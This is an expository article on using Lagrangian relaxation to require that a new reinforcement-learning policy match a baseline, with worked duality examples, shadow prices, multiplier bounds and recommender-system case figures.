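# Lagrangian relaxation of the requirement that a new policy beat a baseline

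## The requirement that a new policy beat a baseline

Lagrangian relaxation is a technique from mathematical optimisation for handling a requirement that makes a problem hard to solve. It replaces the requirement with a term in the objective that rewards meeting it and penalises missing it, then searches for a weight on that term at which the solution meets the requirement. People have applied the technique to cases where an organisation already has a rule for making decisions and will accept a new rule only if it does at least as well as the old one.

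Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, give the example of a manager whose company has logged data from its current strategy. An analyst has used the logs to compute a new strategy, but the manager refuses to deploy it without some assurance that it will perform no worse than the current one. Her refusal is sensible because the new strategy is supported only by a calculation, not a track record. The manager of a hospital or a fund could face the same decision.

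### A recommender and its replacement

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for such a case at Pinterest. The existing video recommender was greedy, meaning that it showed each user the clip with the highest predicted chance of an immediate "save". The researchers trained a replacement to collect as many saves as possible over the whole visit, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a decision rule by trial, error and reward.

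The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the Pinterest case, the state is a numerical summary of the user's interests, plus the last few clips and the user's responses to them. An action is a choice of clip, and the reward is the predicted probability of a save. The process ends when the user leaves.

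A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a single run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With Pinterest's γ of 0.75, a save five clips from now counts about a quarter as much as a save now. The return varies from run to run because users differ and outcomes are partly random, so "the return of a policy" ordinarily means the average over runs, written ρ(π, M) for policy π in the Markov decision process M. The baseline policy, π_B, is the one already in use, which at Pinterest was the greedy recommender.

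Trial and error on live users would annoy them, so the engineers trained the new policy in a simulator built from the greedy recommender's prediction model. The policy picks a clip, the model predicts the response, and that response becomes part of the next state. Ben Ayed and colleagues consider it an advantage that this keeps the new policy close to production behaviour. But the simulator also reproduces the old model's prediction mistakes, so testing in it won't expose them.

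Call the simulator M̂ and the real system M*. The manager's problem is then to find the policy with the highest return in M̂ among those whose return in M* is at least the baseline's. In general form:

maximise f(π) subject to g(π) ≥ b.

Here f is the nominal return, which is to be maximised, g is the guarded return, and b is the threshold that g must not fall below. For Chow and colleagues, f(π) is ρ(π, M̂), g(π) is ρ(π, M*), and b is ρ(π_B, M*). They take b as known, which is reasonable because a policy in daily use has generated plenty of data. Nobody knows M*, so anyone using the formula has to bound or estimate g.

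### When the requirement changes the answer

Suppose f and g are the same quantity. Let π₁ be the policy that maximises it. If any policy π at all clears the threshold, then f(π₁) ≥ f(π) ≥ b, so π₁ clears it too, and π₁ is the answer with or without the constraint. If no policy clears it, the constraint merely announces that the problem has no solution. And when b is the baseline's own return the baseline clears it by definition, so even that cannot happen. The constraint is redundant. (The same goes for any f that always rises when g rises.)

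The argument assumes that training finds the maximiser. Training that stops early may well end below the baseline, but comparing the final policy with the baseline catches that without changing the objective. A constraint inside the optimisation affects the result only when the policy that is best on f falls short of b on g, which can happen only if f and g differ.

Most often, f and g differ because f comes from a simulator and g from the real system. Pinterest tested its new policy in both. The simulator predicted 2.9% more videos watched, 9.1% more watched for at least ten seconds, and 4.8% more saves; a live test on 40 million users gave 8.85%, 15.81% and 3.69%. The simulator understated the gain in videos watched by a factor of three and overstated the gain in saves, the measure the policy had trained on. It still correctly predicted that all three would rise, which would have satisfied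 the manager.

Other simulators do worse. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used eight simulators of shoppers to compare two ranking policies that a large Asian shopping platform had already compared in a live test. The simulated difference in click-through rate ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real one. Their own simulator came closest, at 0.713. All eight put the two policies in the right order, but the one with the lowest ratio showed almost no difference between them, and the study tested only this pair.

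Simulator errors also matter far more when optimising a policy than when comparing two given policies, because an optimiser searches an enormous space for the highest score and can find policies that score well by exploiting those errors. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommender systems built from AI agents, lists as the first risk of simulation that training can fit a policy to the simulator's quirks, so that it gets inflated scores offline and transfers poorly to real users.

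Chow and colleagues bound how far the simulator's best policy can fall short of the truly best policy. If, for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most e in total, and no reward exceeds R in size, the shortfall is at most 2γRe/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With Pinterest's discount factor of 0.75, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is 2.4, while no policy can earn more than 4. With γ at 0.95, the bound is 76, while no policy can earn more than 20. The bound is loose enough that the simulator's best policy could do worse than the baseline, and Chow and colleagues say that nothing guarantees otherwise.

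More data shrinks the error and so, in principle, makes the constraint redundant again, but the amount needed is discouragingly large. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives a formula for how many records of each action in each state are enough. One of the paper's test problems is a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, a baseline that earns 0.4 and a best policy that earns 0.6. The formula is pessimistic, but even with only 25 states it requires about two million records of every move in every square for 90% confidence that the simulator's best policy at least matches the baseline.

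A second way f and g can differ is that f measures a proxy and g measures the goal. *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, by Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, studies the choice of offers on bank websites and illustrates the problem with two hypothetical policies. The first pushes the final offer immediately, and half the visitors click but nobody comes back. The second brings people back several times before they click, and gets 6 clicks from 4 visitors over 17 visits. The first policy gets more clicks per visit (0.5 against 0.35) but fewer per visitor (0.5 against 1.5). If the second policy is the baseline and the analyst maximises clicks per visit, the analyst will choose the first policy, which reaches only a third of the threshold on clicks per visitor, the measure that matters for revenue. The two measures are equal when nobody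 returns, so the gap between them depends on the site. In the bank data, only about 5% of visits were repeat visits.

A similar problem arises in robotics, where designers often add a heuristic reward, such as one for walking like a human, because the task reward (walking fast) gives too little guidance early in training. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) maximise the sum of the two rewards and require the task reward to be at least as high as that of a policy trained on the heuristic alone. Here the task reward is already part of the objective, but the constraint still matters because a policy could raise the sum by giving up speed for a more human gait.

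Finally, f may be an average while g concerns bad outcomes, and then there may be no modelling error or proxy. The company maximises the mean return over all sessions but also wants the worst sessions to meet a minimum return.

### Three readings of "beats the baseline"

The phrase "beat a baseline" doesn't specify which quantities to compare. The weakest reading requires only that the new policy's expected return in the real system be at least the baseline's. Chow and colleagues call a policy safe if it meets this condition.

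Under a stricter version of the requirement, the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline in every plausible model. The analyst does not know the true model, M*, but the data rule out many candidates, and the remaining models form the uncertainty set. Chow and colleagues include every model whose transition probabilities lie within the error bound around the simulator's. If the set contains M*, a policy that meets this requirement also does at least as well as the baseline in expectation on the real system.

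There is a trap in how one makes the comparison, which Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out. The standard test sets the new policy's return in its worst model against the baseline's return in its best model. Those are different models, and only one of them can be the real one. Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies model by model. A small example of theirs has two plausible models and, in the one state that matters, a choice between two actions:

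| | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Always action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each action with probability ½ | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Either action alone improves on the baseline in one model and only ties it in the other. Choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 over the baseline whichever model is true. The coin-tossing policy still fails the standard test because its worst return, 1.5, is below the baseline's best return, 2, and the baseline would fail the same test because its own worst return is also below 2.

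The model-by-model requirement fits the general form if g(π) is the smallest value of ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_B, M) over the uncertainty set and b is zero. Laroche and colleagues use this version, with f as the return in the simulator and a small allowed shortfall in place of the zero. However, Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the smallest difference is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

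The strictest reading is that the new policy must reach the threshold in every run. A policy can beat the baseline in expectation and still fail this requirement. Suppose the baseline yields exactly 2 saves in every session, while the new policy yields 3 saves in nine sessions out of ten but drives the user away with none in the tenth. The new policy averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 saves per session, but one session in ten falls below the threshold of 2.

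The new policy can also pass in every plausible model. If the data are compatible with any failure rate from 5% to 20%, its average lies between 2.4 and 2.85, and it would lose to the baseline only if the failure rate were above one third. More data would give a more precise estimate of the failure rate but would not help the tenth user. Laroche and colleagues distinguish parametric uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true model, from internal uncertainty, which is the randomness that remains once the model is known. A guarantee over the uncertainty set addresses only parametric uncertainty.

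Requiring a new policy to match the baseline's average return in every run is usually too strict. Any baseline whose return varies would itself fail, because it falls below its own average in some runs. In practice, people either cap the probability of a shortfall or set a minimum for the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a specified worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst tenth of sessions, the new policy averages 0 and the baseline 2. Whether that difference matters depends on who is affected by the bad runs. It is probably acceptable for a video service that averages over 40 million users, but probably not for a hospital treating one patient at a time.

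### Where the problem arose, and why people wrote it as a constraint

The problem developed in research on learning from logged data, where it is called safe policy improvement. The setting was often online marketing, where, as Theocharous and colleagues remark, accurate simulators are notoriously hard to learn. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user set a minimum performance level and an acceptable probability of falling below it. Their algorithm returns either a policy that passes a statistical test against that minimum or a message that it found no solution, and they tested it on marketing data from a Fortune 20 company. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still poses the problem as improving on a baseline with high probability, considering all the models in an admissible set. Delgrange,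 Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, observe that most such guarantees cover only learning from a fixed dataset with few enough states to list in a table, and they prove similar guarantees for policies that keep learning as they act.

An alternative to the constraint is to maximise f(π) + c·g(π), with a weight c chosen by hand. This is easy to program and very common, but the manager has no opinion about what c should be. She can ask for "no fewer saves than last quarter", which has units and which anyone can check afterwards, whereas she can't tell what a weight of 0.3 will do until somebody has trained a policy with it and looked at the result. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs, while a method that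 works with the constraint directly needs one. Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about balancing task and heuristic rewards in robotics.

Ramirez and colleagues also have a less technical objection, which may matter more to the manager. Loosening a stated threshold is visible, and somebody has to defend it. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They do accept that a penalty may be the better tool when a quantity is only a preference, to be traded against others at some rate.

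## From the constraint to a Lagrangian, and what the multiplier measures

Like the hand-tuned penalty, Lagrangian relaxation maximises a weighted sum of the two returns, but here the threshold b determines the weight. Moving the requirement into the objective gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = f(π) + λ(g(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the amount a policy's score gains for each unit of guarded return above the threshold and loses for each unit below it. When λ is fixed, the term −λb is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest, but it matters once λ varies.

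### Swapping the order of max and min

Take a single policy and look for the λ ≥ 0 that gives it the lowest score. If the policy meets the threshold, g(π) − b is zero or positive, the lowest score comes at λ = 0, and that score is f(π). If the policy misses the threshold, g(π) − b is negative, and raising λ pushes the score down without limit. Now choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. As long as some policy meets the threshold, this rules out every policy that misses it, and among the rest it picks the one with the largest f. So

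max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)]

is the original constrained problem, rewritten. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives constrained policy optimisation in this form, with a limit on costs in place of a floor on returns.

Nothing has become easier yet, since a score of minus infinity is as rigid as the constraint it replaced. The gain comes from swapping the order: fix λ first, then find the best policy for it. The result is the dual function,

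d(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

and the maximisation inside it has no constraint. If f and g add up two kinds of reward earned in the same system, the analyst can simply give each action the combined reward "nominal plus λ times guarded" and run any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out. That shortcut isn't directly available when f comes from a simulator and g from the real system, because the same action then leads to different next states in the two.

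Swapping the order can change the answer, but only in one direction. Let π be any policy that meets the threshold and λ any non-negative number. Then

f(π) ≤ f(π) + λ(g(π) − b) ≤ d(λ).

The left inequality holds because the added term isn't negative, and the right one holds because d(λ) is the maximum over all policies. Let f* be the best nominal return that a permitted policy can reach. Every value of the dual function is then an upper bound on f*. This is weak duality, and Boyd and Vandenberghe stress in *Convex Optimization* that it holds for any problem, convex or not. The lowest value of d(λ) is the tightest bound, and the duality gap is the amount by which it exceeds f*.

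Weak duality is useful even when the best λ is unknown. If an analyst has a permitted policy with nominal return 14.5 and some λ at which d(λ) = 15, no permitted policy can beat hers by more than 0.5, and she may decide to stop there. The best λ is also easy to search for. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and d is the highest of these lines at each point, so d is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. The hard part is evaluating d, because each evaluation takes a full policy optimisation.

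A policy that maximises the Lagrangian always solves some constrained problem. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed this for arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets. If π maximises f + λg, then no policy with a guarded return of at least g(π) has a higher nominal return, because such a policy would also have a higher weighted sum. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, though it may find none. However, g(π) may differ from b, so the problem that π solves may not be the one the analyst posed.

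### Four policies

Suppose the baseline has a guarded return of b = 10 and a nominal return below 14, and the analyst has four candidate policies. Policy C then beats the baseline on both returns, so the analyst can drop the baseline from the comparison.

| Policy | Nominal return f | Guarded return g | Lagrangian at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 20 − 6λ |
| E | 14.5 | 10.2 | 14.5 + 0.2λ |
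| C | 14 | 11 | 14 + λ |
| D | 11 | 12 | 11 + 2λ |

A is the sort of policy that makes the manager nervous, excellent in the simulator and far below the baseline on the return she wants to protect. At λ = 0 the guarded return doesn't count and A wins with 20. As λ grows, A's score falls by 6 for each unit and C's rises by 1. They meet where 20 − 6λ = 14 + λ, which is at λ = 6/7, or about 0.857. C then stays on top until D catches it, where 14 + λ = 11 + 2λ, at λ = 3. The dual function is therefore

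- 20 − 6λ for λ between 0 and 6/7 (policy A),
- 14 + λ for λ between 6/7 and 3 (policy C),
- 11 + 2λ for λ above 3 (policy D).

The dual function falls on the first interval and rises on the other two, so its minimum is 14 + 6/7 ≈ 14.857, at λ* = 6/7. By weak duality, no permitted policy can exceed this value. The best permitted policy of the four is E, with a value of 14.5, although no λ makes E maximize the Lagrangian.

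A mixture policy can reach 14.857. It draws one policy at random before each run and follows it to the end. Give A a probability of 1/7 and C a probability of 6/7. The averages are

nominal: (1/7) × 20 + (6/7) × 14 = 104/7 = 14.857,
guarded: (1/7) × 4 + (6/7) × 11 = 70/7 = 10.

The mixture meets the threshold exactly and its nominal return equals the upper bound. No other mixture can do better, because the Lagrangian of a mixture is the average of its members' Lagrangians and can't exceed the highest of them. Once mixtures count as policies, the duality gap in this example is zero, and f* is 14.857.

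Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, turned this into a way of computing multipliers, which Everett had left open for problems with several constraints. They chose the probabilities of the options on the list to maximise the average of f, subject to the average of g meeting its limit. This is a linear program, and solving it also gives the multiplier for each constraint. With one constraint, the optimal mixture never needs more than two options, as with A and C. They added that if randomising is acceptable, the analyst should pose the problem over mixtures from the start.

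However, one run in seven follows A, whose guarded return of 4 is less than half the baseline's. The mixture therefore suits only applications that can tolerate some bad runs.

Knowing λ* doesn't by itself give the mixture. At λ = 6/7, A and C both score exactly 14.857, and so does every mixture of the two. An optimiser run at that multiplier may return A, which misses the threshold by 6. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make this point about constrained reinforcement learning in general: even with no duality gap, maximising the Lagrangian at the best multiplier can produce a policy that breaks the constraint. (Methods that adjust λ as they go can end up alternating between A and C.)

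### Complementary slackness

Suppose that the duality gap is zero and that π* is an optimal permitted policy. Then

f* = d(λ*) ≥ f(π*) + λ*(g(π*) − b) ≥ f(π*) = f*.

Both ends are the same number, so everything in between equals it too, and λ*(g(π*) − b) = 0. This condition, called complementary slackness, means that either the multiplier is zero or the optimal policy meets the threshold exactly. In the example, the multiplier is 6/7 and the mixture's guarded return is exactly 10. If b were 3, A would pass with one unit of slack and the multiplier would be zero. The constraint would then be redundant, as it is when a simulator's best policy also does well enough in reality.

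If a manager asks for a policy at least as good as the baseline on the guarded return, then whenever the constraint has any effect she gets one that only ties with it, because the optimisation trades any surplus for nominal return. If g is a pessimistic lower bound on the real return, the true result will probably be somewhat better than a tie. If g is the real return itself and she wants to improve it, she has to set b above the baseline's return.

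### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian lets the analyst miss the threshold on guarded return, but subtracts λ from her score for each unit below it and adds λ for each unit above. If λ is too low, she does best by deploying A and falling short of the threshold, and if λ is too high, she does best by exceeding it. At λ* = 6/7, her best possible score is 14.857, which is also what the mixture gives her under the original constraint, so relaxing the constraint gains her nothing.

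The same number measures what the requirement costs. Let v(b) be the best nominal return at threshold b, with mixtures allowed:

| Threshold b | Best nominal return v(b) | Cost of raising b by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 to 11 | 20 − (6/7)(b − 4) | 6/7 |
| 11 to 12 | 14 − 3(b − 11) | 3 |
| above 12 | no permitted policy | not defined |

Raising b from 10 to 11 lowers the best nominal return from 14.857 to 14, a loss of 6/7. Raising b further to 12 lowers the return by another 3, because the only way to meet that threshold is to shift runs from C to D, which loses 3 units of nominal return for each unit of guarded return gained. At b = 11, any multiplier between 6/7 and 3 minimises the dual function. The lower value is how much the best nominal return rises per unit the threshold is relaxed, and the higher value is how much it falls per unit the threshold is tightened.

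Economists call such a figure a shadow price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the rate at which the optimal value improves as the constraint is loosened, and interprets multipliers in constrained reinforcement learning this way. This helps a manager choose b. She had no opinion about a penalty weight of 0.3, but she can discuss whether one more unit of protection is worth losing 0.86 units of simulated return.

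The multiplier never falls as the threshold rises, because v, the best nominal return achievable at a given threshold, is concave. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this concavity in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. An equal mixture of the best policies for two thresholds has the average of their nominal returns and meets at least the average of the two thresholds, so v at the midpoint is no lower than the average of v at the ends. They also show that concavity and a strictly feasible policy are enough to close the duality gap. Their setting is one system with several rewards, where they could also show that an ordinary policy, which randomises its individual actions, earns the same returns as the mixture.

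Because the price rises, today's multiplier is a biased guide to large changes. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive an inequality that, in this notation, reads

v(b′) ≤ v(b) − λ*(b′ − b) for every other threshold b′.

Tightening the constraint lowers the optimal value by at least as much as the multiplier predicts, and loosening it raises the value by at most the predicted amount. In the example, the multiplier predicts that raising the threshold from 10 to 12 will lower the value by 2 × 6/7 = 1.71, but the actual drop is 3.86. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 2 should raise the value by 6.86 but raises it by only 5.14, because A, the best option, is already permitted at 4. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) accordingly presents the shadow price as a first-order estimate, good only for small changes.

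The multiplier also limits the gain from breaking the requirement. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that a policy that misses the threshold can exceed f* by at most λ* times its shortfall. Policy A misses the threshold by 6, so its nominal return can be at most 14.857 + (6/7) × 6 = 20, and it reaches this bound.

All of this requires the duality gap to be zero. If the manager refuses to randomise, the best permitted policy at b = 10 is E with 14.5, and at b = 11 it is C with 14. Raising b by one unit then lowers the best achievable value by 0.5, not 6/7, and raising it only to 10.2 lowers nothing because E already reaches 10.2. *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for control problems in continuous time, where the equations for an optimal controller always contain a multiplier, but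 the multiplier measures the effect of tightening the constraint only if a suitable duality result holds. An analyst who reports λ as the loss from tightening a requirement should therefore check whether she is willing to deploy the randomised policies on which that figure depends.

### When no policy can meet the threshold

If b = 13, which is more than any of the four policies can reach, every line in the dual function slopes down: 20 − 9λ for A, 14.5 − 2.8λ for E, 14 − 2λ for C and 11 − λ for D. The dual function d(λ) therefore has no minimum, and a search for the best multiplier will raise λ forever as d(λ) keeps falling.

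A multiplier that keeps growing suggests that no permitted policy exists, but a slow search towards a large but finite λ* can look much the same for a while. Weak duality can sometimes distinguish the two cases. At λ = 3 the four scores are −7, 6.1, 8 and 8, so d(3) = 8 and no permitted policy can have a nominal return above 8. But every policy on the list, and every mixture of them, has a nominal return of at least 11. So no permitted policy exists, and the analyst can stop the search.

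In practice people tend to use a cut-off. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, learns a separate multiplier for each situation the car may be in. A multiplier of zero marks a situation as safe, a finite positive one puts it on the boundary, and an infinite one means that no action can satisfy the safety constraint. Since computed multipliers are always finite, the method treats any multiplier above a preset number as infinite. It could therefore misclassify a situation as impossible to make safe when safety is possible but greatly worsens the objective.

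The baseline meets a threshold set at its own guarded return, so the problem is infeasible only if the required improvement over the baseline is larger than any policy can achieve, if the baseline's return is overestimated, or if the new policy's class is too limited to reproduce the baseline.

### How large the multiplier can be

Before starting a search for λ*, it helps to know how far it might have to go. A policy π̄ is strictly feasible if it exceeds the threshold by a positive margin, g(π̄) − b > 0, and the assumption that such a policy exists is Slater's condition. With no duality gap,

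f* = d(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) = f(π̄) + λ*(g(π̄) − b).

The inequality holds because d(λ*) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, π̄ included. Subtracting f(π̄) and dividing by the margin gives

λ* ≤ (f* − f(π̄)) / (g(π̄) − b).

The numerator is the nominal return that π̄ gives up compared with the best permitted policy, and the denominator is π̄'s safety margin. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the bound this way for discounted returns in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) relies on a similar bound for long-run averages. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) credits the underlying lemma to a 2009 paper by Nedić and Ozdaglar.

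In the four-policy example, C has a margin of 1 and falls 0.857 short of f*, so it gives a bound of 0.857, which equals λ*. D has a margin of 2 and falls 3.857 short, which gives a looser bound of 1.93. E has a margin of 0.2 and falls 0.357 short, which gives 1.79. Here f* must be the optimal value with mixtures allowed. Using 14.5, the value of the best single policy, would give 0.5 from C, which is below λ* and so isn't a valid bound.

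The analyst is usually trying to find f*, so she has to replace it in the bound with a known upper limit, such as the highest nominal return without any constraint. In the example that return is 20, and using C then gives λ* ≤ 6. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, returns lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator is at most 1 and the bound becomes one over the margin. Ding and colleagues instead have rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, which allows returns up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound could be a hundred times larger for the same margin.

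Ding and colleagues consider Slater's condition mild because people usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint with a comfortable margin. That is plausible for a robot with a speed limit, since it can stand still, but much less plausible here, where the only policy the analyst knows to be permitted is the baseline. The baseline's guarded return defines the threshold, so its margin is g(π_B) − b = 0, and the bound divides by zero. She needs another policy that is better than the baseline on the guarded return, perhaps one trained on g alone.

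The margin of any such policy is at most the distance between the baseline and the best achievable guarded return, so a baseline that years of tuning have brought close to the optimum leaves hardly any room. The multiplier tends to be large there, because the last improvements in g usually sacrifice the most f. Four policies are too few to show how large it can get, so the next example has one policy for each x between 0 and 1, with f = 10x and g = 10 − 10x². The best achievable guarded return is 10, at x = 0, and that policy serves as π̄.

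| Threshold b | Margin of π̄ | f* | λ* | Bound on λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.316 | 15.8 | 31.6 |

The multiplier grows tenfold each time the margin shrinks a hundredfold. If the baseline is already the best possible, then b = 10 and no finite multiplier is large enough to enforce the constraint. For any λ of 0.5 or more, the Lagrangian is largest at x = 1/(2λ), and that policy falls short of the threshold by 2.5/λ², which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

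The four-policy example has no duality gap even at the highest threshold its policies can meet. With b = 12, only D meets the threshold, with no margin, but every λ ≥ 3 brings the dual function down to D's nominal return of 11. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that linear constraints don't need strict feasibility to close the gap, and mixing a finite list of policies is a linear problem. However, the minimising λ no longer has an upper bound, since 3 and 3,000 are equally good minimisers, and a search could drift between them.

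A simple remedy is to allow a small shortfall ε, as Laroche and colleagues do, and set b to the baseline's guarded return minus ε. The baseline then satisfies the constraint with a margin of ε and can serve as π̄, so λ* ≤ (f* − f(π_B))/ε. If the new policy could gain up to 5 units of nominal return over the baseline and the manager tolerates a loss of 0.1, the multiplier is at most 50. Tolerating a loss of only 0.01 raises this bound to 500.

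### Units

The multiplier λ converts guarded return into nominal return, so it is measured in units of f per unit of g. If f is minutes watched and g is saves, λ is in minutes per save. Measuring f in seconds multiplies λ by 60. Counting saves per thousand sessions instead of per session multiplies g and b by 1,000 and divides λ by 1,000. These changes don't affect the optimal policy or the nominal return lost to the requirement, so a multiplier of 0.01 is no evidence that a constraint hardly matters, and one of 500 may just reflect a guarded return with very small numerical values. When f and g are both in saves, λ is a pure number, and rescaling both together doesn't change it.

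To compare problems, one can use λ*b/f*, which is roughly the percentage of nominal return lost when the threshold rises by 1%. In the four-policy example it is 0.857 × 10/14.857 = 0.58, so a 1% higher threshold loses about 0.58% of the nominal return. When g is the difference between the new policy and the baseline, b is zero and the formula is useless, so the baseline's return is a more sensible yardstick than b. Units cause the most trouble when someone copies a multiplier from an earlier project. If the rewards there were on a different scale, the same λ enforces a different threshold, with no warning during training.

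## The first Lagrangian method for a baseline guarantee under model error

To use the Lagrangian f(π) + λ(g(π) − b), the analyst must be able to evaluate g, which she can't do if g is the return in the real system. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control with a Baseline Performance Guarantee*, proposed a method for an analyst who has a simulator and a bound on its error, but they ran no experiments. Chow and colleagues reworked the method in a paper that first appeared in 2015 and whose current version is dated 2018. That paper also describes some simpler methods, which hold up better.

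### How wrong the simulator can be

Both papers start from an error function e(x, a). Like the single error e in the first section, it bounds the summed error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, but separately for each state x and action a. If the simulator gives a user an 80% chance of staying after a clip and the true chance is 75%, the chance of leaving is also off by 5 points, so the summed error is 0.1. The sum can never exceed 2.

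The limit comes from counting records. Suppose the logs contain N records of action a in state x, and the simulator uses the observed frequencies. Then the analyst can set

e(x, a) = √[(2/N) × ln(|X| |A| (2^|X| − 2)/δ)],

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails somewhere. With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 13.6, so an e of 0.1 takes 2 × 13.6/0.1² ≈ 2,700 visits to each of the 40 state-action pairs. That is about 109,000 records if the logs cover the pairs evenly, which they won't, because the baseline favours some actions over others. Making e ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many records. The requirement also grows with the number of states: with 1,000 states, the same e of 0.1 takes about 141,000 visits to each pair.

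### One process that contains both systems

For a fixed λ, the analyst would like to hand the Lagrangian to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but its two returns come from two different systems. Chow and Ghavamzadeh combine these into one augmented Markov decision process (MDP) by adding an index i to the state. A fair coin sets the index at the start of a run, and it never changes. If i = 0, the run follows the simulator and every reward counts double. If i = 1, the run follows the real system and every reward counts 2λ times. The average over the coin is

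½ × 2 × (return in the simulator) + ½ × 2λ × (return in the real system) = f + λg,

which is the Lagrangian apart from the constant −λb.

The problem is that the policy can depend on the index, which is part of the state. Chow and Ghavamzadeh write the policy as μ(x, i), so it can act differently in the simulator and the real system. Nothing connects the two parts of the policy, so the best choice is the simulator's best policy for i = 0 and the real system's best policy for i = 1. A positive λ rescales the real system's rewards without changing which policy maximises them, so the multiplier no longer controls the trade-off it was meant to control.

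In the earlier example with four policies and a threshold of 10, the combination "A in the simulator, D in the real system" has a nominal return of 20 and a guarded return of 12. The dual function becomes 20 + 2λ, which is lowest at λ = 0, so the requirement appears not to reduce the nominal return. But only the D half can be deployed, and the analyst could have found D by maximising the guarded return alone.

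In general, too, the multiplier falls to zero if some policy exceeds the threshold, and it grows forever if none does. When it is zero, all the rewards in the real half are also zero, so every action ties and the algorithm may return any policy for the real system. Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove a bound on how much real return their policy loses compared with the best permitted one. Every term of the bound has λ as a factor, so at λ = 0 it is zero however bad the simulator is, which can't be right.

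Hiding the index from the policy would restore the trade-off. However, the policy's input would then not identify the system, and standard algorithms for MDPs assume that this input is the whole state.

### A penalty in place of the real system

The real half of the augmented MDP still needs the true transition probabilities. Chow and Ghavamzadeh replace them with the simulator's and compensate by lowering the reward there to

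r(x, a) − γR_max e(x, a)/(1 − γ),

where R_max is the largest size a reward can have. No state can be worth more than R_max/(1 − γ), or less than minus that amount. If the next-state probabilities are off by e in total, the expected value of the next state is off by at most e times R_max/(1 − γ), and that value arrives one step later, hence the γ. Subtracting this amount at every step turns the simulated return into a lower bound on the real one. A policy whose penalised return reaches b is therefore safe.

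This step also makes the index unnecessary, although Chow and Ghavamzadeh keep it. Both halves now follow the simulator's probabilities, so they are one system with two rewards, and the analyst can simply add the rewards up. Dividing the total by 1 + λ, which doesn't affect the best policy, leaves

r(x, a) − [λ/(1 + λ)] × γR_max e(x, a)/(1 − γ).

The policy incurs no penalty at λ = 0, half the penalty at λ = 1, and close to the full penalty as λ grows. Using one policy for both parts restores the trade-off, and any standard solver can handle the problem.

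Chow and colleagues also use the full penalty on its own, without a multiplier. They solve the simulator with the penalised rewards, which they call the reward-adjusted MDP, and deploy the resulting policy if its penalised return exceeds the baseline's true return. Otherwise they keep the baseline. The method is safe and takes about as much computation as solving the simulator.

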